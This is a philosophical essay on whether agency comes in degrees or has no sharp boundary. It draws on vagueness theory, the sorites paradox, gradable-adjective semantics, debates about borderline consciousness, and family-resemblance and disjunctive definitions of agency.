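# Does agency come in degrees, or does it have no sharp boundary?

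## What is the difference between coming in degrees and having no sharp boundary?

Agency is the capacity to act. People have it and stones do not, but philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about many things in between, such as bacteria, companies, chess programs and thermostats. One common claim is that agency is graded, meaning that some systems have more of it than others, in amounts that could be formally measured. Another is that agency is vague, meaning that for some systems, nothing settles whether they are agents at all.

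Coming in degrees and having no sharp boundary sound alike, and writers confuse them, but evidence for one need not be evidence for the other. If a dog has more agency than a worm, it may still be clear whether the worm is an agent.

### What counts as an agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents the standard conception, on which a being has agency if and only if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson gave this view its modern form in the 1950s and 1960s. It also covers some things people do without meaning to. If you turn on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because it came about through something you did on purpose. The usual theory is that a being acts intentionally when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause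 the right movements in the right way. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have such attitudes, which would limit agency to humans.

Others find this far too demanding. In 2009 Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a notion of "minimal agency", on which an agent is a unified thing, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal, which it need not represent in a mind. A bacterium counts as an agent because it keeps itself going by regulating its exchanges with its environment, but a thermostat doesn't, because the account also requires a metabolism.

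Most formal work drops the metabolism requirement too and defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence sorts agents into five kinds. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes the most basic kind, "simple reflex agents", as responding to what they currently sense by fixed rules of the form "if this, do that". A thermostat fits this description well enough. The same paper mentions the biologist Michael Levin's argument that even memories can count as agents. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) is more conservative. It counts robots and all living organisms, including bacteria, but treats companies and nation states as more controversial.

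### Height and "tall"

The difference between the two claims is easiest to see with height. A property is *graded* when one thing can have more of it than another. Height is graded, and we can state it exactly in centimetres.

A word is *vague* when it has borderline cases. A *borderline case* is one in which neither the facts about the thing nor the meaning of the word seems to settle whether the word applies. "Tall" is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him more precisely would not help. Specifying a comparison group would not help much either, because if "tall" means tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman, some eighteenth-century Frenchmen will still be borderline cases.

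The word "tall" has no definite *threshold*, the amount of a graded property at which a yes-or-no word begins to apply. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "tall", whose threshold is open, with "taller than 173 cm", whose threshold is fixed. Someone's exact height settles whether they are taller than 173 cm, but may not settle whether they are tall. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* observes that the comparison "is taller than" also causes relatively little trouble, while plain "is tall" often introduces vagueness. For example, two men can both be borderline tall even when one is clearly taller than the other.

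Borderline cases can arise even where there is no obvious scale. If you cut one head off a two-headed man, it is unclear whether you have decapitated him, and more measurement wouldn't settle the question. "Decapitate" could mean removing a head or leaving someone headless, and nobody has needed to choose between these meanings because people ordinarily have one head.

The claim that agency comes in degrees is about the expression "has more agency than", which corresponds to "is taller than", while the claim that it has no sharp boundary is about "is an agent", which corresponds to "is tall".

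### What vagueness is not

People can be unsure whether something is an agent for reasons that have nothing to do with vagueness. The plainest is ignorance. You may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his mother can work out his body mass index and see whether it exceeds 30. He was a borderline case only relative to a method, in this case looking. Vagueness in the strict sense concerns absolute borderline cases, which no possible inquiry could settle. A good many puzzles about simple organisms are of the boy's kind. Whether a microbe adjusts its behaviour in the light of what happened a few seconds ago is a question for a laboratory. The vagueness claim is about what remains once the laboratory has finished: all the facts about the microbe are in, and it still seems that nothing makes "agent" the right word or the wrong one. (Some philosophers, the epistemicists, hold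 that even then there is a sharp boundary which nobody can find. The word "seems" in the definition of a borderline case leaves room for them.)

Ambiguity is also different from vagueness. "Child" can mean somebody's offspring, of any age, or a young human being. A speaker can clear up this ambiguity by saying which she meant. But she can't remove the vagueness of the second sense, because she can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. We should also respond differently when we discover that a word is ambiguous than when we discover a borderline case. Someone who says that all bachelors are men has nothing to take back on learning that "bachelor" is also a word for a male seal. But someone who says that a ferry is seaworthy should become less sure on learning that it is a borderline case.

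Not all sources separate vagueness from ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity in which a word such as "tall" has many precise readings that are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the two meanings of "bat" are far apart. For agency it is useful to keep vagueness and ambiguity separate, because much of the disagreement is about which sense of "agent" to use. Davidson would have denied that a bacterium is an agent, and Barandiaran and colleagues affirm that it is, but they are using different standards, and neither side treats the bacterium as a hard case. To find out whether "agent" is vague, one has to pick a single sense and ask whether that sense has borderline cases.

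Generality is also different from vagueness. "Child" is general because it covers both girls and boys. "Prime number" is general too, since it covers infinitely many numbers, but it has no borderline cases. So the variety of things that people call agents, from microbes to multinational companies, is not evidence that the word "agent" is vague.

### The sorites paradox

Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, which is named after *soros*, the Greek word for "heap", and is usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. It would follow that a million grains, added one at a time, do not make a heap either.

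The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for a sorites argument. The cases must form a finite series, ordered along a dimension that determines whether a word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, or not noticeably. The word must be true of the first case and false of the last.

Agency has no single obvious dimension to play the part that height plays for "tall", so a series for "agent" takes some constructing. Imagine 10,000 systems in a row. The first is an ordinary person. Each of the others is just like the one before it except for some tiny loss: its plans reach a moment less far into the future, say, or it has one fewer way round an obstacle. The last is a thermostat, which switches a heater on below one temperature and off above another. The argument then goes:

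1. System 1, the person, is an agent.
2. If any system in the series is an agent, so is the next one, because so small a loss cannot turn an agent into a non-agent.
3. So system 2 is an agent, and therefore system 3 is, and so on down the row.
4. Therefore system 10,000, the thermostat, is an agent.

Readers who side with Russell and Norvig may accept the conclusion that the thermostat is an agent. For them, the series can be extended to a brick, which the same reasoning would also make an agent. The argument also works in reverse. If we start from the premise that the thermostat is not an agent and restore what was lost one step at a time, we conclude that the person is not an agent either.

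The natural response is to reject step 2, but in standard logic that means there is a pair of neighbours somewhere in the row, perhaps systems 4,127 and 4,128, of which one is an agent and the other, which differs from it by a moment's foresight, is not. Most people find that very hard to believe. Adding a middle category of near-agents does not remove the difficulty. As Varzi (2003) points out in *Vagueness*, there seems to be no sharp line between the bald and the baldish, just as there seems to be none between the bald and everyone else. Most theorists think the argument goes wrong somewhere but disagree about where, and the main theories of vagueness are largely competing explanations of the error.

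Two features of the puzzle matter for the graded claim. First, it does not depend on imprecise measurement, because step 2 would be just as tempting if each of the 10,000 systems had an exact score. Second, it does not change the ordering of the systems, so someone completely stumped by the argument can still maintain that system 200 has more agency than system 9,000.

### "Agency has no crisp definition"

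Much of the confusion comes from the remark that agency has no crisp definition. Someone thinking about amounts takes this to mean that agency comes in degrees, while someone thinking about hard cases takes it to mean that there is no sharp boundary between agents and everything else. Neither conclusion follows from the remark alone, since a concept might also be hard to define because its instances share only overlapping similarities, which philosophers call "family resemblance".

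Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as coming in degrees. They set aside the search for canonical definitions and place each agent in a space with several dimensions, including representation, goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy, each on a potentially continuous scale. A motion-sensitive light switch scores near the bottom. A sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to anchor, scores higher, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. But Chai and Railton also write that "not all systems are agents", which is a yes-or-no matter, and they say only that there is little reason to deny the larva and the vacuum cleaner "some title to being an agent". The scales measure how much of each feature a system has, but do not specify how much it needs to count as an agent.

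The slide is easier to see in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which uses the word "agenticness" for agency "along a spectrum rather than as a binary property". The "rather than" suggests that one has to choose between the two, but height is a spectrum and being taller than 173 cm is still binary.

At least one recent account, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), separates the two questions. It counts a system as an agent if five elements are present, and uses further elements to refine the degree of its agency. The minimum is "a floor, not a score". This is the right kind of answer, but it still allows borderline cases, because the five elements may be present as "partial structures". The question of where the boundary lies then returns for each element, since we can ask how partial it can be before it counts as missing.

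### Four systems

To help keep the claims distinct, we can score a thermostat, a bacterium, a chess program and a person from 0 to 1 on three features that people often associate with agency. *Flexibility of means* is the range of other ways the system can reach its goal when something blocks the first. *Planning* is how far ahead it works out its steps. *Persistence of goal* is how steadily it keeps the same goal over time and through disturbances. The scores are invented and serve only as illustration.

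| System | Flexibility of means | Planning | Persistence of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Bacterium | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chess program | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Person | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The thermostat can do only one thing and can't plan ahead, but it will hold a room at 20 degrees all winter. The bacterium is just as persistent and has more ways of getting to food. The chess program looks many moves ahead, but its goal lasts only until the game ends. The person scores high on flexibility, foresight and persistence.

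The table has no column for agency. To add one, somebody would have to decide how much each feature counts, as people do when they build a formal measure of agency. Even with the column filled in, somebody would still have to decide what number makes something an agent.

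## Can agency come in degrees and still have a sharp boundary?

Agency can, at least in principle, come in degrees and still have a sharp boundary. Suppose somebody decided how much flexibility, planning and persistence each count for, and gave every system from the thermostat to the person a single score for agency. Agency would then come in degrees. It would have a sharp boundary if "agent" meant "anything that scores above 0.3", but not if it meant "anything that scores high enough". The scores would be the same in both cases, so we can't work out from a scale alone whether agency has a sharp boundary.

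### Four combinations

Being graded and being vague can combine in four ways, and ordinary English has examples of all of them.

| | Vague | Sharp boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | "tall" | "more than 180 cm tall" |
| Hardly graded | "bush", "vegetable" | "prime number" |

"More than 180 cm tall" uses the same scale as "tall" but fixes the threshold. Only height comes in degrees here, since nobody is more "more than 180 cm tall" than anybody else. In *Vagueness, Degrees, and Gradable Predicates*, the linguist Morzycki (2013) says that nobody sensible would bet on whether a stranger will turn out to be tall, because nothing would settle who had won, but that a bet on whether the stranger will be six feet tall is reasonable. If the stranger then measures a hair under six feet, the two sides may quarrel about how strictly they meant "six feet". Morzycki classes that as imprecision, because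 both sides know what the words strictly mean.

Van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness and linguistics*, is less sure that measurements escape vagueness. Anyone who applies "1.80 metres" to real people has to allow a margin of error, which creates a new sorites series: if one height is close enough, so is a slightly shorter one. An attempt to make "agent" exact by attaching a number to it could face the same problem, because a cutoff of 0.3 stays sharp only if people don't accept 0.299 as close enough.

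Some nouns are vague but hardly graded. "Vegetable" and "bush", which van Rooij takes from Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee as examples of vague nouns, have no simple comparatives. Some plants are neither clearly bushes nor clearly trees, yet English has no word "busher". Such nouns may still allow some grading, since people do say that one thing is "more of a heap" than another, but van Rooij leaves open whether this means quite the same as an ordinary comparative. People can also easily mistake how typical something is of a category for how fully it belongs to it. A penguin is just as much a bird as a robin is, though a much less typical one.

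"Prime number", which has no borderline cases, isn't graded either: seven is no more prime than eleven.

So neither claim about agency entails the other. Showing that dogs have more agency than worms doesn't show that agency is vague, because something might still fix the threshold for being an agent. A borderline agent shows that agency comes in degrees only if it is borderline because of *how much* of something it has, unlike the two-headed man who loses one head.

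### "Tall", "bent" and "straight"

Linguists call an adjective gradable if it has a comparative and combines with degree words such as "very" or "completely". Christopher Kennedy's influential 2007 analysis, which builds on earlier work with Louise McNally, sorts these adjectives by where their thresholds lie.

"Tall" is a *relative* adjective: its threshold depends on context. De Vries (2018) points out in *Gradable nouns as concepts without prototypes* that a seven-foot human is tall but a seven-foot giraffe isn't. *Absolute* adjectives have their thresholds at one end of the scale. A very slightly bent wire counts as bent, because "bent" requires only a non-zero amount of bend, but it isn't straight, because "straight" requires maximum straightness. Absolute adjectives are still gradable, since one wire can be straighter than another, but context affects their thresholds much less.

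Comparatives help to tell these adjectives apart. Van Rooij reports that "the floor is wetter than the table" implies that the floor is wet, and "the desk is flatter than the pavement" implies that the pavement is not flat. But "John is taller than Mary" does not imply anything about whether either of them is tall.

We can try this on "agentic", the adjective AI developers use for systems that pursue goals with little supervision. If one chess program is more agentic than another, it doesn't seem to follow that the first is agentic, or that the second isn't. "Agentic for a spreadsheet" also makes sense, as "tall for a jockey" does. By both tests, "agentic" is a relative adjective like "tall". A test with adverbs is less clear. De Vries notes that relative adjectives go well with "incredibly" and badly with "barely", while the reverse holds for many absolute adjectives. "Agentic" sounds fine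 with both. The word is new, and its users may not have settled on a meaning. On balance, though, "agentic" looks both graded and vague.

That is evidence about how people use an adjective. A theorist could define agency differently and put the threshold at either end of the scale.

Setting the boundary at the maximum would not work. No known system has the greatest possible foresight or range of ways around an obstacle, so nothing would count as an agent. There may also be no greatest possible foresight, just as there is no greatest possible height.

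Requiring only a non-zero amount of agency is much more attractive. Under this rule, anything with any capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal is an agent. A person has far more agency than a bacterium, but both are agents, and a brick isn't. The rule also answers the sorites argument. In a row of systems that runs from a person down to a brick, each small loss of agency leaves an agent still an agent, as the argument assumes, except the loss that removes the last trace. It is easy to see why that loss matters, since no agency is left after it.

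The obvious drawback is that thermostats count as agents, as does the float valve that stops a toilet cistern from overflowing. Those who define agency as steering towards a goal may accept this, and Russell and Norvig's textbook category of simple reflex agents already comes close to including such devices.

The rule is sharp only if "zero" is sharp too. De Vries notes that linguists disagree about whether absolute adjectives are free of vagueness. For example, people call a restaurant full when it merely has more guests than usual. The problem is harder for agency. If you nudge a marble at the bottom of a bowl, it rolls back. Is it steering towards a goal to some tiny degree, or not at all? If it is, vastly more things count as agents. If it isn't, the thermostat must have some feature that the marble lacks, such as a sensor or a store of energy, and we would need to check that this feature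 has no borderline cases.

### The noun "agent"

So far we have discussed an adjective, but the dispute is usually about a noun. We ask whether a bacterium is *an agent*, and nouns don't always work like related adjectives.

Some nouns are clearly gradable. De Vries's examples include "idiot", "nerd", "genius" and "sports fan". The test is whether adjectives of size or surprise can express the degree to which the noun applies. An "enormous idiot" is someone very stupid, and a "huge sports fan" is someone very keen on sports, whatever their body size.

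"Agent" fails this test. "An enormous agent" sounds like a physically large agent, and "an incredible agent" sounds like a very good estate agent. Neither phrase means something with a great deal of agency, although "incredibly agentic" does.

De Vries's explanation of the test suggests that being an agent need not be all-or-nothing. De Vries hypothesises that a noun is gradable in this way when membership in its concept comes in degrees and the concept has no *prototype*, meaning an ideal example that embodies it as fully as possible. "Genius" qualifies because, however brilliant someone is, you can imagine someone more brilliant. De Vries follows Kamp and Partee in treating "chair" as a concept with graded membership, but it doesn't qualify because it has a prototype, and "enormous chair" describes only the chair's size.

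So a noun can fail the test either because membership isn't graded or because the concept has a prototype. "Agent" may well have a prototype, and an adult human carrying out a plan is an obvious candidate. The test therefore can't show that being an agent is all-or-nothing.

The grammatical evidence can't show that "agent" has a sharp boundary either. "Enormous bush" can only mean a bush that is large, not something that is a bush to a high degree, yet "bush" is still vague. As far as the grammar shows, "agentic" could be vague because its threshold is unsettled, while "agent" is vague for a different reason or not vague at all.

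### Which comes first, the scale or the word?

Many linguists analyse gradable adjectives by starting with a scale of amounts. They place a yes-or-no word somewhere along the scale, and explain its vagueness by saying that we never settled exactly where. But amounts don't have to come first, and other linguists start with the yes-or-no word and derive the comparison from it.

The approach that starts with amounts is *degree semantics*. In its simplest form, it treats "tall" as a relation between a person and a height:

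- "John is tall" is true if John's height exceeds a standard *s*, which the context supplies.
- "John is taller than Mary" is true if John's height exceeds Mary's.

The standard *s* appears only in the first rule. If the context leaves *s* unsettled, "tall" has borderline cases, but "taller than" is still exact. Fixing *s* at 180 cm removes the vagueness without changing the scale. A degree theorist who thinks agency is graded can therefore say that it has a sharp boundary or that it doesn't, depending on whether *s* is fixed.

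In 1980 Ewan Klein proposed going in the opposite direction. He treated "tall" as a plain yes-or-no word whose application depends on a *comparison class*, the set of things we happen to be comparing. John may count as tall among his colleagues and not among basketball players. Klein then defined the comparative without mentioning heights at all:

- John is taller than Mary if there is some comparison class in which John counts as tall and Mary does not.

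Suppose Ann is taller than Bo, and Bo is taller than Cy. If we compare only Ann and Bo, Ann counts as tall and Bo doesn't, but if we compare only Bo and Cy, Bo counts as tall and Cy doesn't. Whether Bo counts as tall therefore depends on the comparison, even though Bo's height stays the same. From such verdicts we can work out the order Ann, Bo, Cy without measuring anyone.

For this to work, "tall" has to behave consistently from one class to another. If John counted as tall and Mary did not in one class, and the reverse held in another, each would be taller than the other. Van Rooij sets out three constraints, due to Johan van Benthem, that prevent this sort of trouble:

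1. No two classes may give opposite verdicts on the same pair.
2. If some members of a class count as tall and others don't, the same must be true of every larger class that includes it.
3. If a class separates two people, counting one as tall and the other as not tall, then any smaller class that contains them both must also separate at least one pair of its members.

Given these constraints, van Benthem showed that "taller than" has the properties we expect. Nobody is taller than themselves. If Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, Ann is taller than Cy. And if Ann is taller than Cy, then anyone else is either shorter than Ann or taller than Cy (or both). We can therefore group people who tie, line up the groups, and treat each group's place in the line as a degree of height. These degrees only rank people, so we can't tell from them whether the gap between Ann and Bo is bigger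 than the gap between Bo and Cy.

Van Rooij prefers Klein's approach, partly because English makes "taller" out of "tall", and a great many other languages also build the comparative from the plain adjective. That would be strange if the comparative were more basic. Children can also see that one person is taller than another before they can count or use a tape measure. The linguist Edward Sapir argued in 1944 that comparison nevertheless comes first psychologically, and that "good" starts out meaning something like "better than indifferent". Van Rooij concedes that Sapir may be right, but still prefers a theory that follows the order in which languages build the words.

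If Klein is right, people's use of "more agentic than" is poor evidence that there is an underlying quantity to measure. Van Rooij gives an example of comparison without measurement. Most economists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries talked about what was useful but firmly disbelieved that anyone could give usefulness a precise numerical measure.

Klein's method may also not work for the noun "agent". It requires a word whose application changes with the comparison class, and van Rooij notes that nouns such as "bush" are vague without depending much on context. "Agent" seems similar, since a worm doesn't become an agent when we compare it with a thermostat and stop being one when we compare it with a dog. If so, the method can produce an ordering from "agentic" but not from "agent", and the borderline cases of "agent" would not give us a scale.

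### The parallel dispute about consciousness

Philosophers of mind have a similar debate about *phenomenal consciousness*. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there presumably is for a dog but not for a stone. Some philosophers explicitly separate the two claims, accepting that phenomenal consciousness comes in degrees but denying that it has borderline cases.

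Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light. A light can be bright or dim, but if it gives out any light at all, it is on. Experience can likewise be more or less intense, but at any given moment a creature either has some or has none. Simon borrows Kennedy's category of adjectives that require only a minimal amount, such as "bent", and places "phenomenally conscious" in it. Simon denies that claims about who is conscious can therefore be partly true.

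Simon starts from the claim that every borderline case has some description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. "Five foot ten" is such a description for "tall" in a room of average-sized European men, and "earns about $200,000 a year" is one for "rich". Simon then considers philosophical *zombies*, imaginary creatures that are physically just like conscious beings but have no experience. If zombies are conceivable, any physical description of a supposedly half-conscious creature might equally describe a zombie, which isn't conscious at all. So no physical description can show us that the creature is borderline. Simon argues that descriptions in terms of experience can't show this either, and concludes that there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

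Very little of this applies to agency. Simon's argument relies on a gap between physical facts and experience, and Simon says there is no reason to expect a similar gap for most other words. An agency zombie would be a contradiction, because it would notice obstacles, find ways round them, revise its plans and keep reaching its goal, yet have no capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Borderline agents are also easy to describe. A natural candidate is a system that can correct for only one kind of disturbance.

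Even if real action requires consciousness, Simon's sharp boundary for consciousness wouldn't be enough to give agency a sharp boundary. Suppose an agent must be conscious and must also act for reasons. If some conscious creatures were borderline cases of acting for reasons, they would be borderline agents, even if every creature were definitely conscious or definitely not.

Another common objection to borderline consciousness is that nobody can imagine it. We can imagine that being a snail feels like something, or that it feels like nothing, but not that it *sort of* feels like something, since even a faint feeling is a feeling. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) admits that this objection is appealing but thinks its demand is incoherent, because it asks us to imagine what a state definitely feels like when it is indefinite whether that state feels like anything. This is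 like requiring a borderline shade of green to match a sample of definite green. Whether or not this reply succeeds, the objection doesn't apply to agency, because we can think about a borderline agent by describing what it can do, without imagining being one.

Schwitzgebel's own case for borderline consciousness is more relevant. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between the conscious and the non-conscious, or there are borderline cases. Schwitzgebel argues against the first three on broadly scientific assumptions. The objection to a sharp line is that consciousness is a yes-or-no property that depends on graded ones, as baldness depends on the number and thickness of hairs. For example, according to one popular family of theories, a mental state is conscious if enough of the brain has access to the information in it, but there seems to be no exact amount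 at which consciousness should begin.

The same reasoning applies to agency, which rests on graded features such as flexibility and foresight. But it depends heavily on the word "enough", because a graded basis leads to vagueness when a thing needs enough of it and the amount isn't specified. "More than 180 cm tall" is sharp even though height comes in degrees. Any rule that requires only a non-zero amount is also sharp, provided that zero is well defined.

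Schwitzgebel considers two ways of defending a sharp boundary for consciousness. The first is that consciousness arrives suddenly and many other things change with it. Evidence from sleep, anaesthesia, infancy and the animal kingdom doesn't show this happening reliably. The second is that consciousness arrives suddenly while nothing else changes, which is unattractive because consciousness would then make almost no difference to what creatures do. This second defence isn't available for agency, because agency is a capacity to do things and can't appear while everything the system can do stays practically the same. Anyone who believes that agency begins suddenly therefore needs to find a sudden jump in abilities.

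The other defence corresponds to the non-zero threshold. On what Schwitzgebel calls the Luminous Penny View, the simplest conscious creature may have a tiny amount of experience, just as someone with a single penny is almost broke but still has some money. Such a creature is hard to find. Lizards have complex vision, so if they are conscious at all, they presumably have much more than a pennyworth of experience. The same goes for ants and snails. Schwitzgebel points out that David Chalmers followed this line of thought in 1996 all the way down to the thermostat, which distinguishes only between too cold and all right.

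Most people find it very hard to accept that a thermostat is conscious, and for many that is reason enough to give up the view that implies it. It is much easier to accept that a thermostat is an agent, because this doesn't require believing that it feels anything, only that it does a tiny amount of what people and bacteria do much more of. So the non-zero threshold is considerably easier to defend for agency than for consciousness.

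It won't satisfy anyone who wants to count bacteria as agents and exclude thermostats. They need an extra condition, such as having a metabolism, and that condition may have borderline cases too. A virus, for example, has no metabolism of its own but uses that of the cell it infects.

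## What does the family-resemblance argument show about agency?

People, bacteria, companies and chess programs don't seem to share any feature that makes them all agents. They may instead be alike in overlapping ways, as relatives are. If so, we can't define agency by naming a feature that makes all of them agents. Some writers also infer that "agent" has no sharp boundary, and others that agency comes in degrees, but both conclusions need further premises.

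### Wittgenstein on games

The comparison comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he uses it to challenge an assumption that dates back to Socrates. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno explains virtue by describing the virtues of men, women, the young and the old. Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm of them, and he wants to know what makes them all virtues. Ben-Yami (2015), in *Vagueness and Family Resemblance*, shows that Wittgenstein sided with Meno. If someone had asked Wittgenstein what knowledge is, he would have listed examples and added "and similar things".

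In sections 65 to 67 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common, and tells readers to look for a common feature rather than assume there must be one. Many games are competitive, but solitaire isn't, and wars have winners and losers without being games. Olson, in *Williamson on Wittgenstein's "Family Resemblances" and the Sorites Paradox*, adds that chess involves essentially no luck, that the card game War takes no skill, and that a golfer can turn a putting drill into a game and still find it very dull. Wittgenstein finds only overlapping similarities, like the build, eye colour and gait that recur among relatives. He compares the concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, although no fibre runs its whole length.

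A *family-resemblance concept* is one whose instances resemble each other in overlapping ways, but no single feature is both shared by all of them and the reason the word applies. The instances can still share features that don't explain why the word applies. All games are activities, for example, but funerals are activities too, so being an activity doesn't explain why something is a game.

In sections 68 to 71, Wittgenstein says that we don't know the boundaries of "game" because nobody has drawn any, and he describes it as a concept with "blurred edges". The logician Gottlob Frege had argued that a concept without a sharp boundary isn't a concept, just as an area without a boundary isn't an area. Wittgenstein replied that if you point to a spot and tell someone to stand roughly there, they will know what to do.

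Wittgenstein's remarks on numbers suggest that a concept can have sharp boundaries even if its instances share no common feature. He thinks the kinds of number form a family too, in which real numbers resemble rational numbers, complex numbers resemble real numbers, and so on. But he says we could give "number" rigid limits if we wanted to. Ben-Yami points out that we would then have a family-resemblance concept with a determinate meaning. Hommen (2025), in *Family resemblance and the problem of universals*, quotes an earlier passage in which Wittgenstein says that whether we draw such a boundary "depends on us".

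### Is "agent" like "game"?

Elijah Millgram argued in 2010 that "agent" is a family-resemblance concept. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden 2018) presents this as a reply to constitutivists, who try to work out how everyone ought to live from what it takes to be an agent. David Velleman, for instance, holds that all agents aim at self-understanding. Millgram argues that if agents are like games, there is nothing substantial they all have in common, so nothing about how to live follows from being one. You can't work out what a player has to do just from knowing that she is playing some game. This argument doesn't depend on whether agency has a sharp boundary or comes in degrees.

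Millgram's main evidence is that interesting claims about all agents or all actions keep running into exceptions. Even the bland claim that an action makes progress towards an end point has them. Walden doesn't think this is enough, since philosophers may just not have found the right account yet. We can be fairly confident that games have no hidden unity, because humans invented them, but agency may not be like that.

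Another, simpler worry is that defining agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal already names a feature that all agents share. Millgram's supporters could answer that "goal" means different things for a thermostat, a bacterium and a company, so goals themselves share only a family resemblance. That seems plausible, but someone would have to show it. I therefore treat the family-resemblance view as a reasonable hypothesis and ask what would follow if it were true.

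In an online discussion among AI safety researchers about how to define goal-directedness, one participant similarly argued that we should no more expect a formal definition of agency than of tables or democracy. The participant recommended treating agency as "a nebulous cluster of traits" and asking which traits are most useful to include. This phrase combines two separate ideas. "Cluster" suggests that there are several traits, none of them essential, while "nebulous" suggests that the edges are unclear, and a cluster can have clear edges.

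SJ Beard, in *Agency is not a natural kind*, sees agency as a convenient summary of many different facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. Beard thinks a natural kind has either a clear boundary or a clear property that things have to a particular extent, and that agency doesn't really have either. People who say that agency comes in degrees start from much the same picture, but Beard doubts that agency is any one thing that could have degrees, so the picture alone can't settle who is right.

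### The argument, step by step

We can set out the argument with all three conclusions that people draw from it:

1. People correctly call a great variety of things agents.
2. These things resemble each other in overlapping ways, but no one feature is common to all of them and explains why they are agents.
3. So there is no list of features such that every agent has all of them and anything with all of them is an agent. *(No shared defining feature.)*
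4. So some systems are neither clearly agents nor clearly not agents. *(No sharp boundary.)*
5. So some systems have more agency than others. *(Degrees.)*

The third step follows, because if such a list existed, having everything on it would be a feature that all agents share and that explains why they are agents, which the second step rules out. But the fourth and fifth steps don't follow from the first two. We can show this with the scores we invented for four systems on flexibility of means, planning and persistence of goal, by defining "agent" as *anything that scores 0.5 or above on at least two of the three*.

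| System | Flexibility of means | Planning | Persistence of goal | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0.1 | 0.0 | **0.8** | No |
| Bacterium | 0.4 | 0.1 | **0.8** | No |
| Chess program | **0.5** | **0.9** | 0.2 | Yes |
| Person | **0.9** | **0.9** | **0.9** | Yes |

Under this rule, no single feature is necessary. The chess program is an agent without much persistence. A space probe that keeps for years to one carefully planned route, and can't change it, would be an agent without much flexibility. An insect that never plans, but keeps trying new ways to reach the same food, would also be an agent. None of the three features is common to all three agents, but any two of the agents share one.

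Yet the boundary is sharp, because anything with three scores is either an agent or not. There are also no degrees of agency. The person passes three of the tests and the chess program only two, but that doesn't make the person more of an agent, just as a student who gets 90% in an exam hasn't passed it any more than one who gets 60%.

The argument does not need the graded features that the rule relies on, so it does not presuppose degrees. Hommen describes an example from the philosopher Renford Bambrough, in which five objects each have four of the features A, B, C, D and E, and each lacks a different one. Suppose that each feature is either present or absent, and that a word applies to anything with at least four of them. Then no feature is shared by all five objects, the word has a sharp boundary, and nothing in the example comes in degrees.

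The rule is meant as an invented example rather than a theory of agency, and nobody uses "agent" in this way. But an invented example is enough to show that a concept can lack a shared defining feature without being either vague or graded.

A third objection is that the agents in the table do share a feature, because each passes at least two of the three tests. Wittgenstein considered a similar claim about games, that they all have something in common because each has this property, or that one, or some other one. He replied, "Now you are only playing with a word," and said you might as well claim that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres. Whether or not he was right, the objection doesn't save the argument. If passing at least two of the three tests counts as a shared feature, then having one of several properties presumably counts too, and games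 are no longer an example of family resemblance. If it doesn't count, we have a family-resemblance concept with a sharp boundary.

### Cluster accounts of art

Philosophers of art have worked out the logic of such rules in some detail. Berys Gaut proposed that "art" is a cluster concept, and listed ten features that count towards being art, such as beauty, expressing emotion, being the product of great skill, and being the product of an intention to make art. Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, break Gaut's account down into four conditions:

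1. Anything with all the features is art.
2. Some smaller combinations of the features are also enough.
3. No one feature is necessary.
4. All art has at least one of the features.

The two-of-three rule for agents meets all four conditions. Gaut (2005), in *The cluster account of art defended*, concluded that "art" can't be defined. But the two-of-three rule looks very much like a definition, and we can write it out. Let F, P and G stand for scores of 0.5 or above for flexibility, planning and persistence of goal:

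> Something is an agent if and only if it has (F and P) or (F and G) or (P and G).

This is a *disjunctive* definition, a list of alternatives joined by "or". Longworth and Scarantino think art should be defined this way, partly because it solves a problem Aaron Meskin found in Gaut's version. Suppose we add an irrelevant feature to the list, such as dating from a Thursday. All four conditions still hold. Anything with all the features is still an agent, and dating from a Thursday isn't necessary for being one. So dating from a Thursday would count towards being an agent, which is absurd.

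The disjunctive version avoids this by requiring each alternative to be minimal, so that removing any part leaves too little for agency. "F and P and Thursday" isn't minimal, because F and P are enough by themselves. A disjunctive definition can also include features that every agent must have. If every agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, for example, we could add that to all three alternatives, and there would still be several ways to be an agent.

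The family-resemblance argument shows at most that agency has no traditional definition, meaning a single list of features that every agent must have and that together are enough to make something an agent. The argument leaves open whether agency can be defined in some other way.

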